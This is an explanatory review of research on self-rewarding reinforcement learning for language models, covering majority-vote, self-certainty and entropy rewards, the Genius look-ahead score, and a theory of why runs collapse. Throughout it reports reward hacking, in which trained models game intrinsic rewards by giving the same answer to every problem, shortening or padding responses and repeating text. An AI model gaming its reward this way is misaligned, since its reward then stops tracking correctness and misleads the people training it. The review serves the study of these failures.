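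The signals also differ in whether their standards change with the policy. uPRM's standards stay fixed, so the policy can get undeserved high scores only by finding responses that the judge already overrates. SIOP and CoVo take their candidate answers from the policy's own samples, so if the policy drifts towards one wrong answer, the scoring standard shifts too. If all four attempts at a question agree, SIOP gives their answer a weight of 1, whether it is right or wrong.

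## How do self-rewarding loops fail in practice?

When a model's own outputs supply the reward, training often improves accuracy at first and then lowers it. The reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, so it can't be used to detect the failure. In the worst cases, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. The choice of reward, the training problems and the starting model affect how soon a run fails and what the failed responses look like.

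### One run from start to finish

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems. At each step, the model generated eight responses to each of 64 problems, and GRPO rewarded the responses that gave the majority answer. One pass through the data takes about 270 steps. A second run rewarded responses that gave the correct answer instead. The researchers measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

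Early in training, the majority-vote run matched the run with true answers and sometimes exceeded it. The two runs later diverged. The majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on the competition problems fell, and the policy's entropy dropped faster than with true answers.

The researchers also tracked reward accuracy, the share of responses that receive the same reward from the vote as they would from the true answer. By this measure, a wrong vote can do limited harm at first and more later. Suppose the right answer is £66, and of eight responses, three say £68, two say £66 and the others give three different wrong answers. The vote picks £68. The three £68 responses are wrongly rewarded and the two right ones get nothing, but the other three correctly get zero, so reward accuracy is 3/8. If all eight responses later say £68, reward accuracy falls to zero, while the average reward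 has risen from 3/8 to 1. Because all the rewards are then equal, the group provides no gradient to correct the mistake.

Some settings made runs collapse much sooner. When the program split each batch into updates on single examples, the policy changed many times before it wrote new responses, and the run collapsed within 20 steps. With 32 responses per problem instead of eight, it collapsed within 180 steps, although a larger vote should be more reliable. Nearly every setting degraded eventually. He et al. then combined the most stable choices in a longer run, which still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They take this as a sign of a fundamental limit. Results from one small model can't establish that, but they make a badly chosen setting an unlikely explanation.

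### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

The same study compared five intrinsic rewards on this model and dataset, with settings tuned separately for each. In the formulas below, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution at that position, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula | How the run failed |
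|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ | Gradual decline |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | Ever shorter responses |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | Repetition |
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Repetition |

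Papers usually call the fourth reward "trajectory-level entropy" because its average over many samples estimates negative entropy. It depends only on the tokens the model wrote, while the fifth reward uses the whole distribution over possible tokens at each position.

Training with majority voting or self-certainty as the reward ran for a full pass through the data without collapsing. Majority voting scores only the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward any particular wording. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the one the model writes counts for 1/150,000 of the total, so the reward grows mainly when the model makes the many unlikely tokens even less likely. He et al. consider this a gentler pressure than rewarding the probability of the written text.

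Sequence probability strongly favours short responses. A careful 100-token solution with an average log-probability of −0.3 has a probability of about $10^{-13}$. A 10-token guess averaging −1.0 has a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is roughly 500 million times higher. GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so their tiny absolute values don't matter. If one response in a group of eight is far more probable than the rest, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each.

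Dividing by length removes this bias but makes padding profitable, because easily predicted repetition improves both averages.

The reward formula determines which shortcuts are rewarded, but the model and the task affect which one appears first. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), certainty-based rewards made responses shorter and more repetitive at the same time. Between steps 10 and 100, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and the repetition ratio rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030. GRPO's responses stayed at around 5,300 tokens.

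### The same answer to every problem

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model already specialised in mathematics, by majority vote and followed the run to its end. Each step used 16 problems, with 32 responses to each. When the model trained on the DAPO problems, its accuracy on held-out competition questions roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps. At its best, it reached about 75% of the final performance achieved by training with true answers.

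Accuracy then collapsed as the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every prompt, surrounded by a few unrelated tokens. One full response was the word "espionage", a dash and the boxed answer 1. Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on this dataset.

When the model gives the same answer to every question, every vote is unanimous and every response receives the maximum reward. The vote does little to constrain the rest of the text, which Shafayat and colleagues describe as very high in entropy, essentially random. Average log-probability would penalise such text heavily, so a run with that reward would have to fail in some other way.

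The working can also stay sensible while the final answer is wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. In a mechanics problem, it derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0. Both responses earned a reward of 1. The model could evidently still solve these problems, and a judge that read only the working would have found nothing wrong.

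In the DAPO run, accuracy began to fall before the model had seen any problem twice. One pass through the 17,398 problems takes almost 1,090 steps at 16 problems per step, and accuracy peaked about halfway through. It must therefore have fallen because the model learned something that carried over from one problem to the next, not because it memorised wrong answers to repeated problems.

### Better formatting, then worse reasoning

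To study how responses change during training, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *No Free Lunch*) trained several Qwen models on 7,500 MATH problems with self-certainty and the two length-averaged rewards. Each step used eight responses to each of 128 problems. Accuracy usually peaked within about 20 steps and then declined, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained extensively on mathematics, mostly kept improving until the last test at step 80.

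That peak came after about 20,000 responses, while Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote run peaked after 200,000 to 300,000. The models and data differ, but the gap is consistent with the finding that majority voting degrades more slowly than most certainty rewards.

To see where the early gain came from, Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's MATH-500 responses by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required box. The resulting scores match those of the self-certainty run.

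| Training step | Right and boxed | Right but not boxed | All right answers | All wrong answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 | 235 |

The benchmark counts a right answer only if it is in a box. The score rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in the first 20 steps because the model boxed more of its right answers, while the number of right answers, boxed or not, barely changed. By step 40, the score was back to 52.6%, and the model gave 30 fewer right answers than at the start. (The paper swaps the two totals for step 40, so its text gives the fall as 291 to 235.) A drop of 30 could be partly noise, but the score kept falling, to 45.4% at step 80, so the model had lost some of its ability to find right answers.

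Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder of a polynomial division, $-13x+3$, but kept checking it until it reached the limit of 3,072 tokens per response. After 40 steps of training on token entropy, it solved the problem directly. After 80 steps, it still answered directly, but it added the $x$ terms incorrectly, got $-5x+3$ and didn't check its answer.

Zhang and colleagues link this change to 14 "transitional words", including "but", "wait", "check" and "alternatively". A model tends to be uncertain when it writes these words, so a reward for certainty discourages them. Over 80 steps of self-certainty training, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 in Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.007 to 0.003 in Qwen2.5-3B. On this account, losing some of these words helps a hesitant model stop repeating the same reasoning, but a model that loses too many no longer catches its mistakes.

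The examples fit this explanation well, but the counts support it less consistently. In Qwen3-4B, the frequency of these words stayed between 0.042 and 0.044 after step 20, yet accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 57.1% to 52.2% between steps 20 and 40. A direct test would be to keep these words in the responses during training and check whether accuracy still declines.

### The number of training problems

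Training on fewer problems can be safer. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward separately on random subsets of DAPO-17k, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the amount of training was equal.

Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and those with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. When the three smallest sizes were repeated with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did. The threshold lies between 128 and 512 problems for this model, these settings and this length of training.

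Training was most stable in the runs that repeated each problem most often. With 32 problems, the model practised each one 600 times, while with 16,384 it saw each about once. He and colleagues suggest that a small set leads the model to overfit locally, without changing how it approaches problems in general. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, instead attributes the effect to parameters that all the problems share. The next section discusses this theory.

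The small runs were stable even when the votes were wrong. In one test, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and received over 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the votes during training was right, yet accuracy on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competition problems still rose. Those gains can't have come from learning correct answers. A better benchmark score after a short run is therefore weak evidence that the reward tracks correctness.

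The small size of the datasets is also why training on the test questions themselves tends to be safe. Majority-vote training on the 40 AMC problems improved accuracy on them and on AIME without collapse. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Once their model settled on one answer to each problem, the votes were unanimous and provided almost no further training signal.

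The threshold probably varies. Shafayat and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 919 older AIME problems for ten passes and saw no collapse, even though 512 problems were too many for the smaller model. But ten passes took only about 570 steps, and the same model's run on DAPO was still near its peak at that point, so a longer run might have failed. On 12,000 MATH problems, performance collapsed after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. The researchers suspect that harder problems, such as those in DAPO, bring collapse sooner.

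In another comparison, He and colleagues trained for one pass on each of four datasets. The runs on the two largest, with 40,000 and 56,000 problems, showed clear hacking, while the runs on the smaller two were still steady or improving. A pass through a larger dataset also takes more steps, so the hacking could be due to the number of problems or to longer training. The experiment with equal steps separates these two factors.

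### The starting model

He and colleagues compared 11 models from the Qwen and Llama families, using the same majority-vote reward on DAPO-17k. Reward accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, fell almost to zero by step 200. It stayed above 0.8 throughout for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. Its developers had started from Qwen's mathematics model, which was also stable without that training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from written reasoning.

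All the Llama models collapsed. The 8-billion-parameter base model was first, by step 40, followed by the versions with extra mathematics training, with supervised fine-tuning and with instruction tuning, in that order. Instruction tuning helped Qwen much less than Llama. Qwen's instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a majority-vote reward of 1 by step 180, as did its base model.

Smaller models stayed stable for longer than larger ones, though this finding is tentative because it rests on two pairs of models. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted considerably longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics training lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. He et al. suggest that larger models respond more strongly to noisy rewards.

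Models that gain more from self-rewarded training may also collapse sooner. Zhang et al. blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each blend with self-certainty as the reward. Blends with an initial entropy of 0.489 or more improved clearly, while a blend at 0.436 and the instruction-tuned model at 0.377 improved little or not at all. They conclude that an intrinsic reward helps models that start out uncertain. He et al. found that base models, which start with higher entropy, collapse sooner than fine-tuned ones. Both findings can be true, since an uncertain model has more to gain from becoming decisive but may also have less reliable votes.

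The division between base and instruction-tuned models in *No Free Lunch* is less clear than it seems. Zhang and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as base models, but Qwen uses those names for the versions with further training and adds "Base" to the names of the base versions. The gains of these two models show that a fine-tuned model can also improve when it has a correctable habit, such as writing past the length limit.

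### What this implies for look-ahead scores

The published results for Genius show none of these failures. However, its foresight score has the same form as the average log-probability reward that led to repetition in experiments by He and colleagues, except that it covers only the simulated continuation instead of the whole response.

Zhang and colleagues tested the average log-probability reward on five models. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 during training.

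| Model | Start (%) | Step 20 (%) | Step 40 (%) | Step 60 (%) | Step 80 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | Collapsed | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 49.4 | Collapsed |

The collapses in these experiments involved extremely large gradients and a sudden drop in response length, so even this reward doesn't always fail through repetition. The last row matters most because Xu and colleagues trained the same model with Genius, which raised its average over seven reasoning tests by 3.5 points. With the online reward, the same model's accuracy never rose above its starting level on MATH-500, and on GSM8K it fell from 86.0% to 69.9% in 60 steps.

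The reference model can't fully explain this difference, because the runs by Zhang and colleagues also included a weak KL penalty towards a reference model (coefficient 0.005). The training prompts, loss and test settings differed as well. But the most relevant difference for collapse is probably that Genius fixes its pairs before training, so the policy can't raise its own scores. One pass through the Magpie pairs takes about 780 updates, which is more than many of the failed runs lasted. Majority-vote training was also more stable when Shafayat and colleagues fixed the labels in advance, which a later section examines.

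Repeated rounds would remove this protection, because in each new round the trained model would write the candidates, simulate the futures and score them. If the reference model were also replaced each round, as is usual in iterated DPO, it would limit how far the policy moved in one round but not its total drift. Repeated rounds of Genius could therefore fail in the same way as online training on average log-probability, though this is an inference, not an experimental result.

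Selecting the top-scoring response could make a rare flaw common over several rounds of training, even if the first round changes little. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1% of the simulated futures are repetitive and that a repetitive future always gets the highest score. Genius compares eight candidates at a time, so at least one is repetitive in $1 - 0.99^8 = 7.7\%$ of comparisons, and repetitive responses make up 7.7% of the winners. Suppose also that each round moves the model's share of repetitive responses a tenth of the way towards their share among the winners. The model's share would rise to 1.7% after one round, 4.5% after three and 41% after ten. This calculation leaves out the push against repetitive responses that the program happens to draw as losers.

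Premature answering is another possible shortcut, besides repetition. The foresight score leaves out the probability of the candidate step itself. A step that jumps straight to an answer could therefore score well even if the model is unlikely to write it, because only a short, predictable closing line remains. Repeated training could favour such steps, which would look more like the short responses in the coding experiments than repetition does.

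Accuracy was still rising at the end of Genius's single round, but the early part of a run that later collapses looks the same.

No published study appears to have repeated look-ahead scoring and training over many rounds. The closest evidence comes from methods that score whole responses. Self-Rewarding Language Models improved over three iterations, and self-consistency preference optimisation improved over two. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports three rounds of label-free DPO on logic puzzles with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, with smaller gains in later rounds, while a single round with true answers reached 46.6%. Adding a final round with true answers raised accuracy to about 53%, so the label-free gains had slowed well before the model reached its limit. A few rounds of preference training can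 help without causing collapse, but further rounds might still cause it, since majority-vote training with fresh votes at each step improved for hundreds of steps before it failed.

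## Why do the gains come first and the collapse later?

Intrinsic rewards make a model more likely to give the answers it already gives most often. This raises accuracy at first, because the most common answer is right more often than a single sampled answer. If the model learned each problem separately, training would end with the model always giving the answer to each problem that was most common at the start. But all problems share the model's parameters, so a small push towards one answer across all problems can grow unnoticed until the model gives that answer whatever the problem.

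### Sharpening on one problem

Let $p$ be the share of a model's responses to a problem that end in the majority answer and so earn a reward of 1. As in the derivation of DPO, the policy that best trades this reward against a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ is the old policy multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. One full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant:

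$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $\beta = 1$, a majority answer's share rises from 0.40 to 0.64 after one update, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the result is the same whether the majority is right or wrong. In the coat example, if 40% of the attempts say £68 and 35% say £66, three updates reduce the share of the correct answer, £66, to 4%. All responses with the majority answer gain by the same factor, whether they reached it by sound working or a lucky guess.

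Real training uses a much smaller $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a full update would multiply the odds by about 22,000, so in practice the learning rate determines how fast the model changes. He et al. trained a model separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer's share started between 7% and 15%, reached 80% to 91% by step 20, and was at least 98.5% at step 50.

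### A convergence theorem and its assumptions

He et al. prove that majority-vote training converges to a policy that gives only the initial majority answer. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step.

A rising share need not reach 1, however. The sequence 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, in which each increase is half the last, never passes 0.60. The proof in the appendix makes the stronger assumption that every step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the full update. That is enough for convergence, but ordinary training may not satisfy it, because as the share approaches 1, most groups of responses are unanimous and provide no gradient, so the steps get smaller. The theorem's stated rate, in which the shortfall from 1 shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step, requires every step to complete the full update.

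It is safe to assume a stable majority with 1,024 responses, but less safe with the eight that He and colleagues normally used. If two answers have shares of 60% and 40%, a vote of eight picks the less common one 29% of the time, counting ties as half. Training still favours the more common answer on average, as *Co-RL* (2026) proves for two answers and an odd number of responses. But an even split is unstable, so chance can decide which answer takes over when the shares are close.

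The derivation also restarts from the current policy at each update, whereas GRPO usually penalises distance from a fixed reference model. *SIMIT* (2026), which presents a method for training vision-language models on test questions, shows that with a fixed reference, repeating the exact update changes nothing after the first time. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the share would stop at 0.64. A correct minority answer would still lose probability, but more updates would not lower it further. A fixed reference offers little protection in practice, because with a penalty as weak as $\beta = 0.005$ the share would stop at a value indistinguishable from 1.

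*PowerFlow* (2026) separately proves that the policy converges to a single output when the penalty is measured from the previous policy. The proof uses the expected reward in place of sampled votes, so it doesn't cover the noise of real training either.

Some sharpening may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave random rewards in a simple choice between two equally good options. GRPO shifted probability towards whichever option was already more likely, while REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, did not. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under two algorithms that follow the true gradient more closely than GRPO. Under GRPO, accuracy rose with one random seed and fell with another.

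### Why a model can learn from itself at all

A model's own outputs contain no information that the model lacks. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gains to computation. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but searching for its most probable response is intractable in the worst case. If probable responses tend to be good, the model contains useful knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Huang and colleagues call training towards such responses sharpening. As in Genius, the computationally demanding search happens only once, during training.

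Their theory measures how hard this search is with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the untrained model's most probable response to prompt $x$. In the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}$. For a response like the earlier 100-token solution, with a probability of about $10^{-13}$, a program would have to draw ten trillion responses to expect to see it once. Huang and colleagues therefore also analyse a looser target, a response that is nearly the most probable. Final answers are much easier to cover, because many different solutions can end in the same one.

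In experiments, drawing up to 50 responses and keeping the most probable one beat ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 for every combination of model and task, and beat greedy decoding for at least one model on every task. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 responses, and in some cases more responses made the results worse. Llama 3.2 3B's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, and for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the most probable responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Rewarding sequence probability during training produces the same kind of response.

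Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the most probable of 50 responses. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy showed relative gains of 19% on MATH, 12% on a logic test and 2% on GSM8K over greedy decoding before training. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, and choosing it requires correct answers. The original model also scored the responses throughout, so the training target stayed fixed, unlike in online training.

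### The gap that training uses up

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain from checking its own work. Let $J(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$, and let $\tilde f$ be the same model's responses after it has discarded those that fail its own check. The generation–verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f) = J(\tilde f) - J(f)$$

If 60% of all responses are correct and 70% of the responses that pass the check are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. Song and colleagues mostly used written checks, such as having the model explain its verdict and give a score from 1 to 10.

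The same definition applies to majority voting, where passing the check means matching the majority answer. If the majority answer is correct and has a share of 0.40, filtering raises accuracy from 0.40 to 1, a gap of 0.60. After the three updates in the first example, the gap is 0.07. Sharpening thus shrinks the gap it depends on. If the majority answer is wrong, the gap is negative from the start.

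Song and colleagues saw this with written checks too. They trained Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own filtered GSM8K solutions, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every model size. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, because the models became more reliable on problems they could already solve but lost some rare correct solutions. For the two smaller models, accuracy after the first round rose by more than the gap could explain, because training also taught them the required answer format.

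On some tasks, models have almost no gap from the start. Qwen2 72B answered 41% of the factual questions in Natural Questions correctly, but its gap was below one point. A model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a useful gap. Filtering raised Qwen2 72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%. Most models in the study couldn't reliably check a sudoku, although the rules are simple.

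### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 epochs each, using average log-probability as the reward. They tracked whether the model's greedy answer was right and whether the response with the highest reward was right.

The greedy answer went from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it started with. The response with the highest reward largely determined the outcome. That response was usually right on the two problems that improved, and it alternated between right and wrong on the one that got worse.

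He and colleagues then picked six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. They again trained on each separately, and tested the model on the two problems that had improved in the earlier experiment. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right. Training had made the model more decisive overall, which helped on problems where it already leaned towards the right answer. Because the test problems came from that group, the experiment shows that such transfer is possible but not how common it is.

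*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports the same effect in a normal run with many problems. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was correct for 13 of those 66, about three times as many as random variation between samples would produce. A vote among 64 responses also became 8 points more accurate. If training had only sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, the votes would not have improved, so the model must have learned something useful from other problems.

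In the same study, majority voting gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of responses. Its errors on different problems also pushed the model in almost unrelated directions, with an average alignment of 0.0003, compared with 0.0063 when a randomly chosen response supplied the label. Unrelated errors largely cancel, which helps explain why early training on votes resembles training on correct answers. But the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 84% to 75% between steps 8 and 20, a small early warning sign.

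### What one-problem sharpening can explain

Ding simplifies a problem to two possible answers, + and −, and asks how an average update changes the model's preference between them. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers +, and let $z = \ln(p/(1-p))$ be its log-odds. The model gives three responses, and each one that matches the majority receives a reward.

A response of + loses only if both of the others say −, so it wins with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. A response of − wins with probability $1-p^2$. The difference is $2p-1$, and the average change in $z$ is proportional to

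$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

At $p = 0.6$, a + response wins 84% of the time and a − response 64%, so the drift is $F = 0.24 \times 0.20 = 0.048$. $F$ is zero at an even split, rises to a maximum of 0.096 at $p = 0.79$, and falls back to zero as the model becomes certain. With three responses, GRPO gives the same curve multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$.

This curve can produce an early gain followed by a decline simply because a model tends to be more confident when it is right. In an invented example, a model gives the right answer 75% of the time on 70% of its problems and 45% of the time on the rest, so its average accuracy starts at 66%. The drift is almost four times as strong on the first group as on the second, so the first group improves faster than the second declines, and average accuracy climbs to about 72%. It then settles at 70% as accuracy approaches 100% on the first group and zero on the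 second.

But accuracy in this example ends above its starting point. If every problem keeps its initial majority answer, final accuracy equals the accuracy of the initial majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single response. Sharpening on each problem separately therefore can't explain runs in which accuracy falls far below its starting level or in which the model gives the same answer to every problem. He et al. attribute collapse to problems on which the model is confidently wrong, but such problems limit the gain without making the model fail on problems it used to get right.

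### Why many problems fail together

Ding traces such failures to the shared parameters and writes the log-odds for problem $i$ as

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a preferred number, a habit of formatting or a bias towards short answers. With $N$ training problems and a learning rate of $\eta$, the average change per update is

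$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average drift over all problems. Each problem gets only a $1/N$ share of the updates to its own parameter, while every update affects the shared one. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the two coefficients are equal for 100 problems, and for 1,000 problems the shared one is ten times larger.

If the model prefers + on half the problems and − on the other half, equally strongly, the two halves' pushes on $v$ cancel. Suppose each preferred answer has a share of 0.6. A chance imbalance then shifts every problem towards + by 0.1 in log-odds. The model becomes more confident where it prefers + and less confident where it prefers −, so the push towards + grows from 0.048 to 0.058 while the push towards − shrinks from 0.048 to 0.037. The larger push then moves every problem further towards +.

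This feedback works only where $F$ rises with $z$, which is where $p$ lies between 0.21 and 0.79. Outside that range, a more confident problem pushes less, so the shift shrinks. Sharpening carries each problem out of the unstable range, but the time this takes grows with $N$. The shared shift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$, so a larger training set gives it longer to grow. By the time the problems leave the range, the shift has multiplied by

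$$\left(\frac{F_{\max}}{F_0}\right)^{\lambda^2 N}$$

where $F_0$ is the drift at the start and $F_{\max} = 0.096$. If the shift starts at a small size $\delta$, set by random noise in the updates, it becomes large enough to overturn individual preferences at about

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln(F_{\max}/F_0)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and an initial majority share of 0.6, the ratio $F_{\max}/F_0$ is $0.096/0.048 = 2$, so the shift doubles once for every 100 problems in the training set. The required hundredfold growth takes about 660 problems. With an initial share of 0.7, the ratio is only 1.15 and the critical number is about 3,400.

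This also explains the delay. A tenfold increase in the shift, from 0.01 to 0.1, moves a share of 0.60 only to 0.62. Sharpening can raise accuracy while the shared shift is still too small to notice. Another tenfold increase is enough to reverse the answers to uncertain problems. Wrong votes that largely cancelled at first then start to push in the same direction.

He et al. found that collapse began between 128 and 512 problems. The similarity to 660 is no evidence for the theory, because nobody has measured $\lambda$ or $\delta$ in their model, and other plausible values would give very different thresholds.

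### Simulations and a small Transformer

Ding simulated this two-answer model with random sampling, actual votes and small batches. The initial majority was right on 80% of the problems. Above a critical number of problems, the reward rose to 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. The probability of collapse rose from 0 to 1 as the number of problems tripled or quadrupled.

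| Setting changed | From | To | Critical number of problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strength of shared effect, $\lambda$ | 0.28 | 0.035 | 60 → 5,750 |
| Initial majority share | 0.54 | 0.75 | 189 → 8,740 |
| Problems per batch | 8 | 128 | 355 → 765 |
| Responses per problem, with GRPO | 3 | 16 | 548 → 1,557 |

The formula predicted these trends well but overestimated the threshold when $\delta$ was set to 0.01, as the simulated shift had to grow only about 14-fold, not a hundredfold. Using the 14-fold figure lowers the critical numbers in the worked example to about 380 and 1,900. Adam, the usual optimiser for language-model training, raised the threshold about ninefold compared with plain gradient descent.

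The answers to problems that started outside the unstable range never changed, even in runs ten times as long. But in a mixed set, where 70% of the problems had a majority share of 0.88 and the rest 0.57, the model still collapsed, though only after around 14,700 problems.

The table shows whether a run collapses, not how soon, so the effect of more responses does not contradict the result from He and colleagues, whose run with 32 responses collapsed sooner than those with eight. Larger votes also make the drift steeper near an even split, so the shared shift can grow faster in a run that is already above the threshold.

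Sharpening one problem can also make the model more confident in its existing answers to others, so the whole set leaves the unstable range faster. Ding's theory predicts that when this effect is strong enough, training does not collapse, however many problems it includes, and the simulations match this prediction. The improvement that He and colleagues saw on two unseen problems may be an example of such transfer.

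Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. It learned briefly from labels, then only from its own majority votes. One version could favour the same answer for every input. The other version's output was the difference between the network's scores for the original input and for the input with the two groups swapped, so any bias towards one answer appeared in both scores and cancelled.

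None of the 168 runs without a shared bias collapsed. When Ding added one back that was about as strong as each problem's own effect, or stronger, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is strong evidence that a shared bias can cause collapse, at least in this network. In the ordinary version, one model never collapsed with 16 problems and always did with 512 or more.

Predicting collapse before training was much harder. Forecasts based on the initial network were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The forecasts ranked the risks fairly well but underestimated them. One network predicted to be almost completely stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. In some networks, training weakened the protective effect between problems, which the theory treats as fixed.

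Ding has not tested the theory on a full-size language model and calls this the most important next step. The theory is also limited by its assumption that all problems share a few possible answers. In the two-answer model, both answers are plausible for every problem, but on most competition problems the answer 1 may start with almost no probability. A shared push would have to raise that probability before 1 could win any votes. The theory therefore offers a good explanation for why collapse depends on the number of problems, but its numerical thresholds shouldn't guide real training yet. Adding a reward for varied answers prevented the single-answer collapse in the Transformer but did not preserve accuracy, as the next section explains.

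### Can sharpening add new abilities?

Much of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more likely. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), after training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 29 GSM8K problems that it had previously failed with greedy decoding. The original model had solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5%. This isn't very surprising, because failing one greedy attempt is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

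Sampling from a sharpened version of the original distribution can also reproduce some of the benefit without training. In its review of earlier work, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that this came close to GRPO on MATH-500, and cites evidence that sharpening can make majority votes less accurate. The drop in accuracy fits the loss of rare solutions that Song and colleagues found.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, used reinforcement learning to compare sharpening with training on task rewards in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. On mathematics, sharpening alone gave limited gains and was unstable, while adding the task reward gave larger and steadier gains. This suggests that rewarding correct answers does more than sharpen the model.

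Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can produce abilities the original model lacked. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents theory and experiments in which a model gets better at simple sub-tasks and then combines them into solutions it could not produce before. *KARL* (2026) reports that, for agents that search for information over many steps, the best of two attempts after three rounds of training scored higher than the best of 16 from the original model. Sixteen attempts may be too few to find everything the original model could do, but the result is hard to explain as a small increase in reliability.

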